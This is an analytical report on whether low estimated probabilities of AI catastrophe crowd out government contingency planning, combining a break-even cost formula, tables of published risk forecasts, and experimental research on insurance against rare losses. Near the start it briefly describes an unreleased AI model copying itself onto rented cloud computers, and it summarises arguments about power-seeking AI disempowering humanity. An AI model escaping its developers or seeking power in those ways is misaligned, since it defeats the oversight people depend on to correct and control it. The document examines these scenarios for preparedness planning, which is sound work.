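# Why low probability estimates for AI catastrophe can crowd out contingency planning

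## What the claim is and how to test it

A contingency plan sets out in advance who will respond to an event once it has begun, and with what powers, tools and money. Governments keep such plans for floods, epidemics and electricity grid failures. Whether governments and AI companies should also keep them for severe AI failures depends partly on how likely those failures are, and published estimates differ enormously. People who think a severe AI failure is unlikely may prepare very little for one. That can be sensible, but it can also be a mistake by their own estimates if the expected loss, after accounting for the low probability, is still large enough to justify the cost of a plan.

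An imaginary official responsible for handling civil emergencies in a large country puts the chance of a severe AI failure, meaning an AI-caused event that does national-scale harm or worse, at 0.1% a year. When a colleague asks to see the plan for one, the official replies that there is none because the event is so unlikely. The annual chance is small, but it adds up to about 2.5% over 25 years, and the loss could run to trillions of dollars.

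In this report, *crowding out* means preparing less for an event than one's own estimates of its probability and the resulting loss would justify, because the probability is small. To decide whether the official is making this mistake, we need to know what kind of preparation is missing, which event the 0.1% refers to, and what a plan would cost and achieve.

### Responding to a failure and preventing one

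Prevention, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, makes a failure less likely. Contingency planning limits the harm if a failure happens anyway. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A planner would want to know who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need, such as access to the cloud companies and the authority to order a shutdown. A government can spend heavily on testing without answering any of these questions. The level of funding for safety research is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone has a contingency plan.

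Another distinction is between extinction and lesser failures. Public argument about AI risk often focuses on *p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. This is mostly the wrong number for contingency planning, because nobody can carry out a response plan after extinction. Smaller failures are more likely, and a plan might stop one from leading to extinction.

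How much more likely a smaller failure is than an existential catastrophe depends on how much damage counts as a failure. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The fourth is that AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%) gives about 14%. Including the last two, that the power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe, lowers the estimate to about 5%. On these estimates, a trillion-dollar failure is nearly three times as likely as an existential catastrophe. A year later, Carlsmith raised the 5% to more than 10%.

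### What the published estimates cover

Two older exercises still shape the debate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the AI forecasts of 88 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions, and about 30 AI specialists. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be scored yet, so for those the organisers rewarded the participants who best predicted what the others would forecast. The specialists' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise in which 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent two months debating the question. The sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the worried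 group put it at 20%, and neither group changed its estimate much.

The other exercise is a 2023 survey of people who had published AI research, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The survey gave each participant one of three similar questions. The broad one, about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, drew a median of 5%. A narrower one, which counted only cases in which humans could not control the AI systems, drew a median of 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broad one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was contradicting themselves, but the medians are too imprecise to read to the nearest percentage point.

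Newer figures cover more kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's numbers and reasons, and revise their answers. For each of 24 AI risks within their expertise, the 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about both large and moderate disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

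AI models now produce estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading models, along with the expert panel's overall figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the broad question from the 2023 survey. Their answers are close together, but 18% of the written explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what humans have written. Finally, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) quotes the forecasting website Metaculus as of March 2026.

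| Who estimated | Event | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% (median) | Hadshar |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 12% (median) | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Hadshar |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 3% (median) | Hadshar |
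| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | Grace and colleagues |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | 2025–2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 of the 24 risks (means) | Saeri and colleagues |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Human extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | 5% from all causes, about 3 points of it from AI (mean) | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
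| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe: over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe: at least 10% of people die | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |
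| 241 AI models, November 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) | Kauk |

Individual estimates vary even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe and Yann LeCun's of effectively zero. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects estimates from people at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

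The rows of the table measure different quantities. The Delphi experts' 10% and the expert panel's 0.3% both run to 2030, but the Delphi threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion, while the expert panel's is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The Delphi estimates may also be biased upward. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists for their knowledge of AI risks, did not test their forecasting skill, and note that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. They also warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, which would make catastrophe seem nearly certain, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some of the 24 risks, such as inequality and environmental harm, have no moment of onset for an emergency plan to respond to.

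The official's event falls somewhere between the rows of the table. The expert panel's 62% by 2050 is too high for a severe AI failure, because an accident that kills 50 people would meet the panel's lower threshold without being a national disaster. The 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity is too low. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, those two figures are roughly 4% and 0.08% a year. An official's estimate of 0.1% is close to the lower figure, so it isn't alarmist by the panel's standards.

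The panel's answers also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert puts the probability of the larger catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. To settle on an estimate, an official also has to decide which pace of progress to expect.

### When a plan is worth its cost

A plan's value depends on how much of the expected harm it would remove. As Saeri and colleagues describe it, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 roughly advises spending in proportion to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by loss. Expected harm is a reasonable way to rank risks, but it cannot justify any particular plan, because for some large risks, no available plan would reduce the harm.

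Let *p* be the probability of the event in a given year, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that loss the plan would avert, and *C* the yearly cost of the plan. The plan saves *rL* if the event happens, so its expected saving each year is *prL*. It is worth having when the saving exceeds the cost:

*prL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*rL*)

The right-hand side of the second expression is the **break-even probability**. Preparing in proportion means adopting only the plans whose break-even probability is below one's own estimate of *p*.

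Suppose a severe AI failure would cost the official's country $10 trillion, and a plan costing $20 million a year would reduce that loss by 1%, or $100 billion. The plan breaks even if the probability of failure is 0.02% a year ($20 million divided by $100 billion), or once in 5,000 years. The official's estimate of 0.1% is five times that. At 0.1%, the plan saves an expected $100 million a year, which is more than it costs, so the official should have one.

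These figures are illustrative. The figure for *r* has the weakest support, since nobody has observed a government respond to a severe AI failure and measured the losses it averted. If the plan would avert 0.2% of the loss instead of 1%, the break-even probability rises to 0.1% a year and the official is indifferent between having a plan and not having one. If it would avert less than 0.2%, having no plan is the correct choice. A loss of $2 trillion instead of $10 trillion, or a cost of $100 million instead of $20 million, would also make the official indifferent.

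An online exchange about p(doom) concerned much the same issue. The post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that once the probability of existential catastrophe exceeds 1%, its exact value changes few priorities. One reply objected that such estimates determine budgets and affect whether AI researchers make any advance preparations. Another said that the useful quantity is how much action can change the outcome. The formula is consistent with all three points. An official who puts the probability at 0.1% a year and one who puts it at 10% should both fund the $20 million plan. Only the second should fund a further plan that costs $500 million a year and averts another 1% of the loss, because its break-even probability is 0.5%.

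The formula also goes wrong quickly if *p* and *L* belong to different events. Take one of the Delphi study's risks at 10% over five years, or about 2.1% a year. That sounds far more pressing than the official's 0.1%. But a loss at the bottom of the study's catastrophic range is $100 billion, so a plan that averts 1% of it saves only $1 billion, and a cost of $20 million a year puts the break-even probability at 2%. The plan barely pays. (Many losses in that range would be much larger, which would lower the bar.)

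Using p(doom) as the probability of *any* severe AI failure produces the opposite error. The 2022 superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 0.005% a year if the risk is spread evenly. An official who relied on that figure would drop the plan, because it is below the 0.02% break-even point. The same forecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe comes to nearly 0.03% a year, which is above it. Both figures are probably too low for a $10 trillion failure, a much smaller disaster than the death of a tenth of humanity. Spreading the risk evenly is also a simplification. The four AI models' estimate for a catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%, with most of the risk in later decades. That later risk strengthens the case for a plan, since a plan takes time to build.

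### What would count as crowding out

A low estimate crowds out contingency planning only if the person plans less than their own break-even point justifies. A second official who shares every figure in the base case, but puts the chance of failure at 0.01% a year, is consistent in also having no plan. They may badly underestimate the danger, but that is a dispute about AI, which evidence about how people handle small probabilities can't settle.

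A small budget for AI emergencies does not by itself prove the claim. An investigator would also need the official's estimates of the probability and the loss, a rough idea of what a plan would cost and achieve, and reason to think the official did nothing because the probability was low. An official who skipped the plan because their own department would have had to pay for it also under-prepared, but for a different reason.

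One comparison would isolate that cause. A 0.1% yearly chance of losing $10 trillion and a 10% yearly chance of losing $100 billion carry the same expected loss, $10 billion a year. A $20 million plan that averts 1% of either loss is therefore worth $100 million a year in both cases. If an official buys the plan for the likelier, smaller loss but refuses it for the rarer, larger one because the event is too improbable, the low probability estimate has crowded out planning. Aversion to ruin would not justify that choice, because it is a reason to insure against the larger loss.

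There are four views of why people who think a severe AI failure unlikely might prepare so little, and of whether they are wrong to:

- People treat small probabilities as zero: once a risk falls below a certain level they stop attending to it, however large the loss.
- A small probability justifies little planning, because plans for rare and unfamiliar events mostly would not work, which leaves *r* close to zero.
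- Incentives matter more than estimates, because those who would pay for the plan are often not those who would bear the loss.
- Planning should not depend on likelihood at all. Mengesha and colleagues take this position: experts disagree too much about AI for anyone to rank its dangers by probability, so governments should build capabilities that would help in many different scenarios.

Different evidence would support each of these views. If people round small probabilities down to zero, preparation should drop sharply below some probability even where the expected loss stays the same, and describing 0.1% a year as 2.5% over 25 years should restore some of it. If little planning is the right response, plans made in advance should have averted little in real emergencies, or improvised responses should have done about as well. If incentives matter most, preparation should follow liability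 and budgets, and organisations whose leaders give high estimates should be no better prepared than the rest. The case for ignoring likelihood is a recommendation, so observing what officials do cannot confirm or refute it. It is strong if a short, affordable list of capabilities would serve in most scenarios. If the list is too long to afford, planners have to choose among scenarios, and it is hard to see how they could do that without judging which are more likely.

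## The view that people treat small probabilities as zero

Nobody has time to weigh every unlikely disaster. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, call this limit a "finite reservoir of concern". On this view, if a risk's probability is below some cut-off, the **threshold level of concern**, people give the risk no further thought and act as if it could not happen.

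Sorting risks this way does little harm when the possible loss is small, but it can do great harm when the loss is enormous, because people sort before they consider the size of the loss. An official who puts the chance of a severe AI failure at 0.1% a year, and whose threshold is higher than that, never multiplies the probability by a loss of $10 trillion, so raising the estimated loss to $20 trillion would make no difference.

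### Who insures against an unlikely loss

Insurance is a convenient way to test this, because an experimenter can make a loss rarer and larger while keeping the expected loss the same. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) did this in a series of laboratory games. In the simplest, participants imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns holding 1,000 balls. One urn had a single blue ball that carried a loss of 1,000 points, another had 250 blue balls that each carried a loss of 4 points, and the rest fell in between. Every urn had an expected loss of 1 point, and the insurance premium was also 1 point. Participants preferred to insure against the frequent small losses.

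In a second, more lifelike game, participants ran a simulated farm for about five hours, choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance, and their pay depended on how the farm did. Each of five natural hazards carried an expected loss of $495, and insurance against any of them cost $500. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that 73% of participants insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm.

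The 1977 paper offers two explanations, the threshold and the possibility that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Under the second, someone facing a 0.2% chance, or 1 in 500, of losing the farm will take the gamble if that loss feels less than 500 times as bad as paying the premium, even though they haven't ignored the probability. The farm results fit both explanations. They don't show the sharp drop that a single shared threshold would produce, but we would expect a gradual decline if people's thresholds differed.

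Later experiments often failed to reproduce the preference. Theil reviewed them in *To Insure or not to Insure?* (2000) and gave 118 students in Vienna a questionnaire with the same structure as the urn game. It stated losses in money instead of points, and expressed probabilities as the number of losses per thousand. The students showed the opposite preference.

| Yearly or per-draw chance of loss | Farm game: loss | Farm game: share insuring | Theil: share preferring insurance |
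|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | – | 59.8% |
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% | – |
| 0.5% | – | – | 59.0% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% | 57.3% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% | 41.9% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% | 36.8% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% | 28.2% |

Theil compared the results of several studies and concluded that the original preference was an artefact of presenting the problem as urns and points. This seriously weakens the evidence from the urn game, but has less effect on the evidence from the farm game, which already stated its losses in dollars. Still, a tendency that reverses when the wording changes is a weak basis for predicting what governments will do about AI.

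### Why the average hides two groups

The share of people who buy insurance doesn't show how much the others care about the risk. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, therefore asked people to bid real money for insurance. *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), an earlier report on this research, describes the procedure. The experimenters counted red and white poker chips into a bag in front of eight students. If a red chip was drawn, anyone without insurance lost $4. The four highest bidders got insurance and paid the fifth-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the insurance was worth to them.

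When the chance of a red chip was 20% or more, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, about a quarter of the students bid nothing, and others bid far more than the expected loss. The average was about two and a half times the expected loss, which looks like excessive caution, but few students bid close to that average. When the experimenters raised the loss to $40, the expected loss at 1% was 40 cents. The most common bid was about a dollar and the second most common was zero. The 1993 paper reports that this split lasted through 50 rounds.

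The 1987 report explains the high bids as a failure to adjust far enough. People who don't dismiss the risk start from the full loss, *L*, and work downwards towards the expected loss, *pL*, but stop slightly short. If they leave out a fraction *β* of the adjustment, their bid is

*B* = *pL* + *β*(*L* − *pL*)

The best fit for *β* was only about 2.3%. With a $40 loss and a 1% chance, a bidder should come down $39.60, from $40 to 40 cents. Falling 2.3% short of that reduction adds 91 cents, making the bid $1.31, more than three times what it should be. With a 40% chance, the same 2.3% shortfall raises the bid by only about 3%.

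These zero bids are the best laboratory evidence for the threshold. The students knew the loss and had watched the chips go into the bag, so ignorance can't explain the bids. Bidding zero was also cheaper than overinsuring. In one version with more than 100 draws, people who always insured paid around $100 to avoid an expected loss of about $40, and some went broke, while people who never insured typically lost $40 once. An official who habitually ignores unlikely losses may have correctly learned that doing so usually works out better.

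The experiments are less helpful for estimating how many officials would bid zero. Two studies of rare losses give some idea of how ordinary participants vary. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, a web-based experiment on hurricane insurance, 63% of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large sums at stake in which many people would pay nothing and many others would pay a surprising amount. Fewer people paid nothing when the probability was ambiguous than when they had an exact figure. Since estimates of AI risk are extremely ambiguous, this finding is a reason to expect people to dismiss that risk somewhat less often than a known 1% chance.

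Training also seems to matter. The 1987 report mentions a similar experiment by Camerer and Kunreuther in which business students who had studied probability bid close to the expected loss even when the chance of loss was low. A ministry with risk analysts may respond more like those students than like the quarter who bid zero, provided the minister listens to the analysts.

### Telling one small probability from another

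People may also fail to act on a small probability without treating it as zero. *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001) describes an experiment by Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, published the same year, about a fictitious chemical plant in New Jersey that might release a deadly substance. Participants saw the probability of the danger and, for comparison, the chance of dying in a car accident, then said how risky the plant seemed. Their answers did not distinguish between 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million, even though the highest of these probabilities is a hundred times the lowest.

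A later experiment separates this insensitivity from rounding to zero. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 people points worth money and a choice between two gambles. The riskier gamble offered larger gains but had a 15 in 10,000 chance of wiping out all of a player's points. For about half the participants, the other gamble had no such risk, and a slight majority of them chose it. For the rest, the other gamble had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out all their points, and most of them chose the riskier one.

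If people had treated a risk of 15 in 10,000 as zero, the first group should also have gone for the larger gains. They noticed the risk but seem to have missed the fifteenfold difference between two small risks. The size of the possible loss, which ranged from 3,000 to 7,000 points, also made little difference.

The official's $20 million plan is worth buying at 0.1% a year but not at 0.01%. An official who reads both numbers as "very unlikely" will decide on other grounds, and may plan too little or too much. Low estimates could therefore crowd out planning even if nobody rounds them to zero.

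Many people don't try to find out how likely a risk is. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, cite a study in which only 22% of participants sought information about probabilities when judging risky managerial decisions. They suggest that comparisons with familiar risks make small probabilities easier to use. They also argue that most lessons about individuals apply to firms and governments, though they offer far less evidence for this than for the findings about individuals.

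### How a rational person can end up unprotected

Ignoring a small risk need not be a mistake in reasoning. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, propose that people choose rationally but have to pay, in money, time or worry, to discover how likely a rare event is. Their 2001 draft sets out the model. A person knows how large the loss would be but not its true probability or the price of insurance, and has three options:

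- ignore insurance;
- pay the cost of finding out, then decide whether to buy;
- buy immediately from some insurer, at whatever price it charges.

The person uses their initial beliefs to estimate the expected benefit of each option, and looks for information only if that is better than both alternatives. Someone whose first guess is low expects little benefit from looking, so they don't look and never learn that the guess was wrong.

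A simple example, not taken from the draft, shows how this happens. Suppose a flood would cost a homeowner $100,000, and the homeowner dislikes risk enough to value full cover at twice the expected loss. The homeowner thinks insurers are equally likely to charge a fair price of 1.25 times the expected loss or an inflated price of 3.25 times. Finding out the true risk and the price would take an afternoon, which the homeowner values at $50. The figures below are for one year.

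| | First guess: 0.1% | First guess: 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cover to the homeowner | $200 | $2,000 |
| Fair price / inflated price | $125 / $325 | $1,250 / $3,250 |
| Expected gain from ignoring insurance | $0 | $0 |
| Expected gain from buying immediately | −$25 | −$250 |
| Expected gain from looking first | −$12.50 | $325 |

A homeowner who looks into insurance before deciding has an even chance of finding a fair price. For one who guesses 0.1%, cover at that price would be worth $75 more than it cost. Half of that is $37.50, less than the $50 value of the afternoon spent looking, so ignoring insurance is the best choice. If the true chance is 1% and the price is fair, this homeowner has made no error of logic but gives up cover worth $750 more than its price every year.

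People could avoid the effort of searching by buying insurance immediately. Kunreuther and Pauly note that this makes sense for someone who trusts insurers to charge reasonable prices, but they suggest that many people expect to be overcharged.

This homeowner also has a threshold, because looking is worthwhile only once the first guess exceeds about 0.13%. If the house were worth ten times as much and the other amounts grew in proportion, but looking still took one afternoon, the threshold would fall to about 0.013%. A rational threshold falls as the possible loss grows, whereas the psychological threshold described at the start of this section stays the same.

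So the homeowner who guesses 0.1% is badly informed, but this isn't an example of a low estimate crowding out planning. The effort of finding information can't explain the zero bids in the poker-chip experiment, because the students already had all the information they needed.

Search costs are also a weak excuse for a government. Suppose the official could commission a $1 million study to find out whether the $20 million plan would work. Counting only the first year's savings, the study and the plan together would be worth their cost at any probability above 0.021%. If the study had only a one in ten chance of showing that the plan would work, and the official would drop the plan if it didn't, the study would be worth commissioning at any probability above 0.03%. Both thresholds are below the official's own estimate of 0.1%.

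### Whether commentators make this mistake about AI

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that prominent commentators on AI overlook a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present harms. Price thinks the editors dismissed the warnings of leading AI scientists without the expertise or certainty to justify it. Ignoring a real risk of catastrophe does far more harm than investigating a false one, so the burden of proof falls mainly on those who want to set the concern aside.

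Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten humanity. Price also discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers overruled engineers' warnings before its fatal launch in 1986.

An obvious objection is that the rule would let anyone halt anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Price agrees that this worry is reasonable and says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But Price thinks the worry is irrelevant to AI, because the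 probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

The published estimates mostly support Price. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, far higher than the odds of the stranger paying up. Price's reply is weaker against someone like Yann LeCun, whose estimate is effectively zero. Price asks such people whether they have allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

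The argument is weaker as an explanation of the *Nature* editors' position. Price says the "most charitable explanation" is that they missed the rule. But they may have thought the probability was truly negligible, or that talk of distant disasters was drawing attention away from present ones, which was the editorial's stated complaint. Neither view involves accepting a 0.1% chance and then treating it as zero. Price doesn't report what probability the editors had in mind, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

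The rule is also of limited use for choosing contingency plans. Price gives the official a good reason to investigate severe AI failures, but whether to buy a particular plan still depends on how much of the loss it would avert.

### Why people also overreact to small risks

Two well-known findings seem to conflict with this view. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Someone who gives a 1% chance the weight of a 3% chance will pay too much for insurance, which is roughly what the high bidders in the poker-chip experiment did.

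The conflict may be partly explained by how small the probabilities are. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, argue that people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. The usual mathematical versions of prospect theory include only the overweighting, so they imply that people will insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at an unfair price, but al-Nowaihi and Dhami point out that people don't. Researchers haven't agreed on the probability at which overweighting stops, and in the poker-chip experiment some people overweighted a 1% risk while others ignored it.

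Perfors and Van Dam summarise research showing that people give small probabilities too much weight when they read a description of them, and too little when they learn about them from experience. Their example is motorcycling, which kills around 1 in 10,000 riders. Most people never know anyone who died that way, so in their experience the risk is zero. Those who do know someone will probably overestimate the risk.

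The other finding is that the emotional force of an outcome can crowd out attention to its likelihood, which Sunstein and Zeckhauser call *probability neglect*. A frightened person might pay nearly as much to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk as a 1 in 1,000 risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's examples of overreaction include driving instead of flying, and keeping children home at Halloween because of extremely rare reports of razor blades in sweets. The name is confusing here, since people who ignore a risk altogether are neglecting its probability too.

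Which of the two reactions people have often depends on whether something reminds them of the danger. The 1987 report by McClelland and colleagues describes homeowners in New Jersey who would not test their houses for radon, an invisible radioactive gas, although the local risk was high. Some of the same people were very worried about barrels of low-level radioactive waste at a nearby factory, which probably threatened them less. Smells, fences, news coverage and frightening consequences make people more concerned about a risk, while long familiarity makes them more likely to dismiss it. In the laboratory, bids fell gradually after a long run of harmless white chips and rose after a red one, although the probability had not changed.

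The same researchers found both reactions among people living near a landfill in California. One group rated the health risk about as low as that of consuming saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and another rated it about as high as that of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. Public opinion on AI could plausibly divide in a similar way. An official who has only a number in a report, and years of experience without a severe AI failure, is more likely to dismiss the risk. After a frightening incident, the same official might spend far more than the estimate justifies, even if the incident had barely changed the estimate.

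## The view that a small probability justifies little planning

An official with no plan for a severe AI failure may have thought about the risk, rather than rounding 0.1% down to zero, and decided that the 0.1% is only a guess, that a plan would hardly help, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. Governments have to choose what to worry about, and they don't worry much about alien invasions, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

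### Whether the estimates are reliable enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people shouldn't accept a probability estimate without a justification. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anybody would ask for the evidence. A government that acts on a forecast has to be able to justify that forecast to the public, especially if the policy restricts people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor find no such justification for the published estimates of existential risk from AI.

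Most risk estimates come from counting similar past events. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

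A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable model. For asteroids, scientists estimate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, then use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable model for AI. Some researchers assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and doesn't help predict whether people could control such a system.

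That leaves personal judgement as the basis for an estimate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. An estimate near the top of that range was at least 100 times as high as one a quarter of the way up the superforecasters' range, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. The written explanations contained few quantitative models. They included speculation, such as a scenario in which AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

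Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good forecasting record on ordinary questions is poor evidence of skill on rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and even there the exaggeration barely worsens the second forecaster's score under the usual scoring rules. With a floor of *ε*, the average difference in score is of order *ε*² under the logarithmic rule and *ε*³ under the Brier rule. Chance variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so telling the forecasters apart takes about 1/*ε*⁴ questions under the logarithmic rule and 1/*ε*⁶ under the Brier rule. For a floor of 1%, that is a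 hundred million and a trillion questions, respectively.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, the logarithmic rule would usually distinguish them after little more than a thousand questions. So measuring skill on rare events is difficult but possible. The better objection is that a thousand settled questions about rare events would still include nothing much like an AI takeover.

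Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is better off giving a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI development have the burden of proof.

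That is a reasonable position on restrictions, but a contingency plan restricts nobody until an emergency begins. An unreliable estimate can also be too low. One reader of the essay made this point in reply, and added that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be large. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replies that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable and complements scenario planning. Forecasters are easiest to hold accountable when they predict AI progress, because the results arrive soon enough to score, and Narayanan and Kapoor support those forecasts too.

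*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the same two writers, calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, a *speculative* risk. This is because the true risk may be zero, and research could show that it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

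The official can allow for this possibility. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the true risk is zero, and otherwise trust the 0.1% estimate. Their overall estimate is then 0.05% a year, still above the 0.02% at which the $20 million plan in the base case breaks even. They would have to be more than 80% sure that the risk was zero to justify dropping the plan. Waiting for better evidence might be sensible if that evidence were certain to arrive before a failure, but it isn't.

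### Whether a plan would change the outcome

Price, discussed in the previous section, thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the published probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees, arguing that what matters is the probability that your action changes the outcome. Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

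For a contingency plan, the equivalent quantity is *r*, the share of the loss that the plan would avert. In the base case, the $20 million plan averts 1% of a $10 trillion loss. If it averted only 0.01%, or $1 billion, the break-even probability would rise from 0.02% to 2% a year. At a probability of 0.1% a year, the plan would then save an expected $1 million and cost $20 million, so the official would be right not to buy it.

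Even a competent plan could have an *r* of 0.01%. It might avert 1% of the loss if the failure happened as its writers expected, but have only a one in a hundred chance of fitting the failure that actually occurred. This is a serious possibility for AI because experts disagree about what a severe failure would look like. Emergency powers can also do harm. If the plan caused a mistaken shutdown once every 20 years, at a cost of $1 billion each time, it would cost an extra $50 million a year on average. The break-even probability would then rise to 0.07%, even with *r* at 1%.

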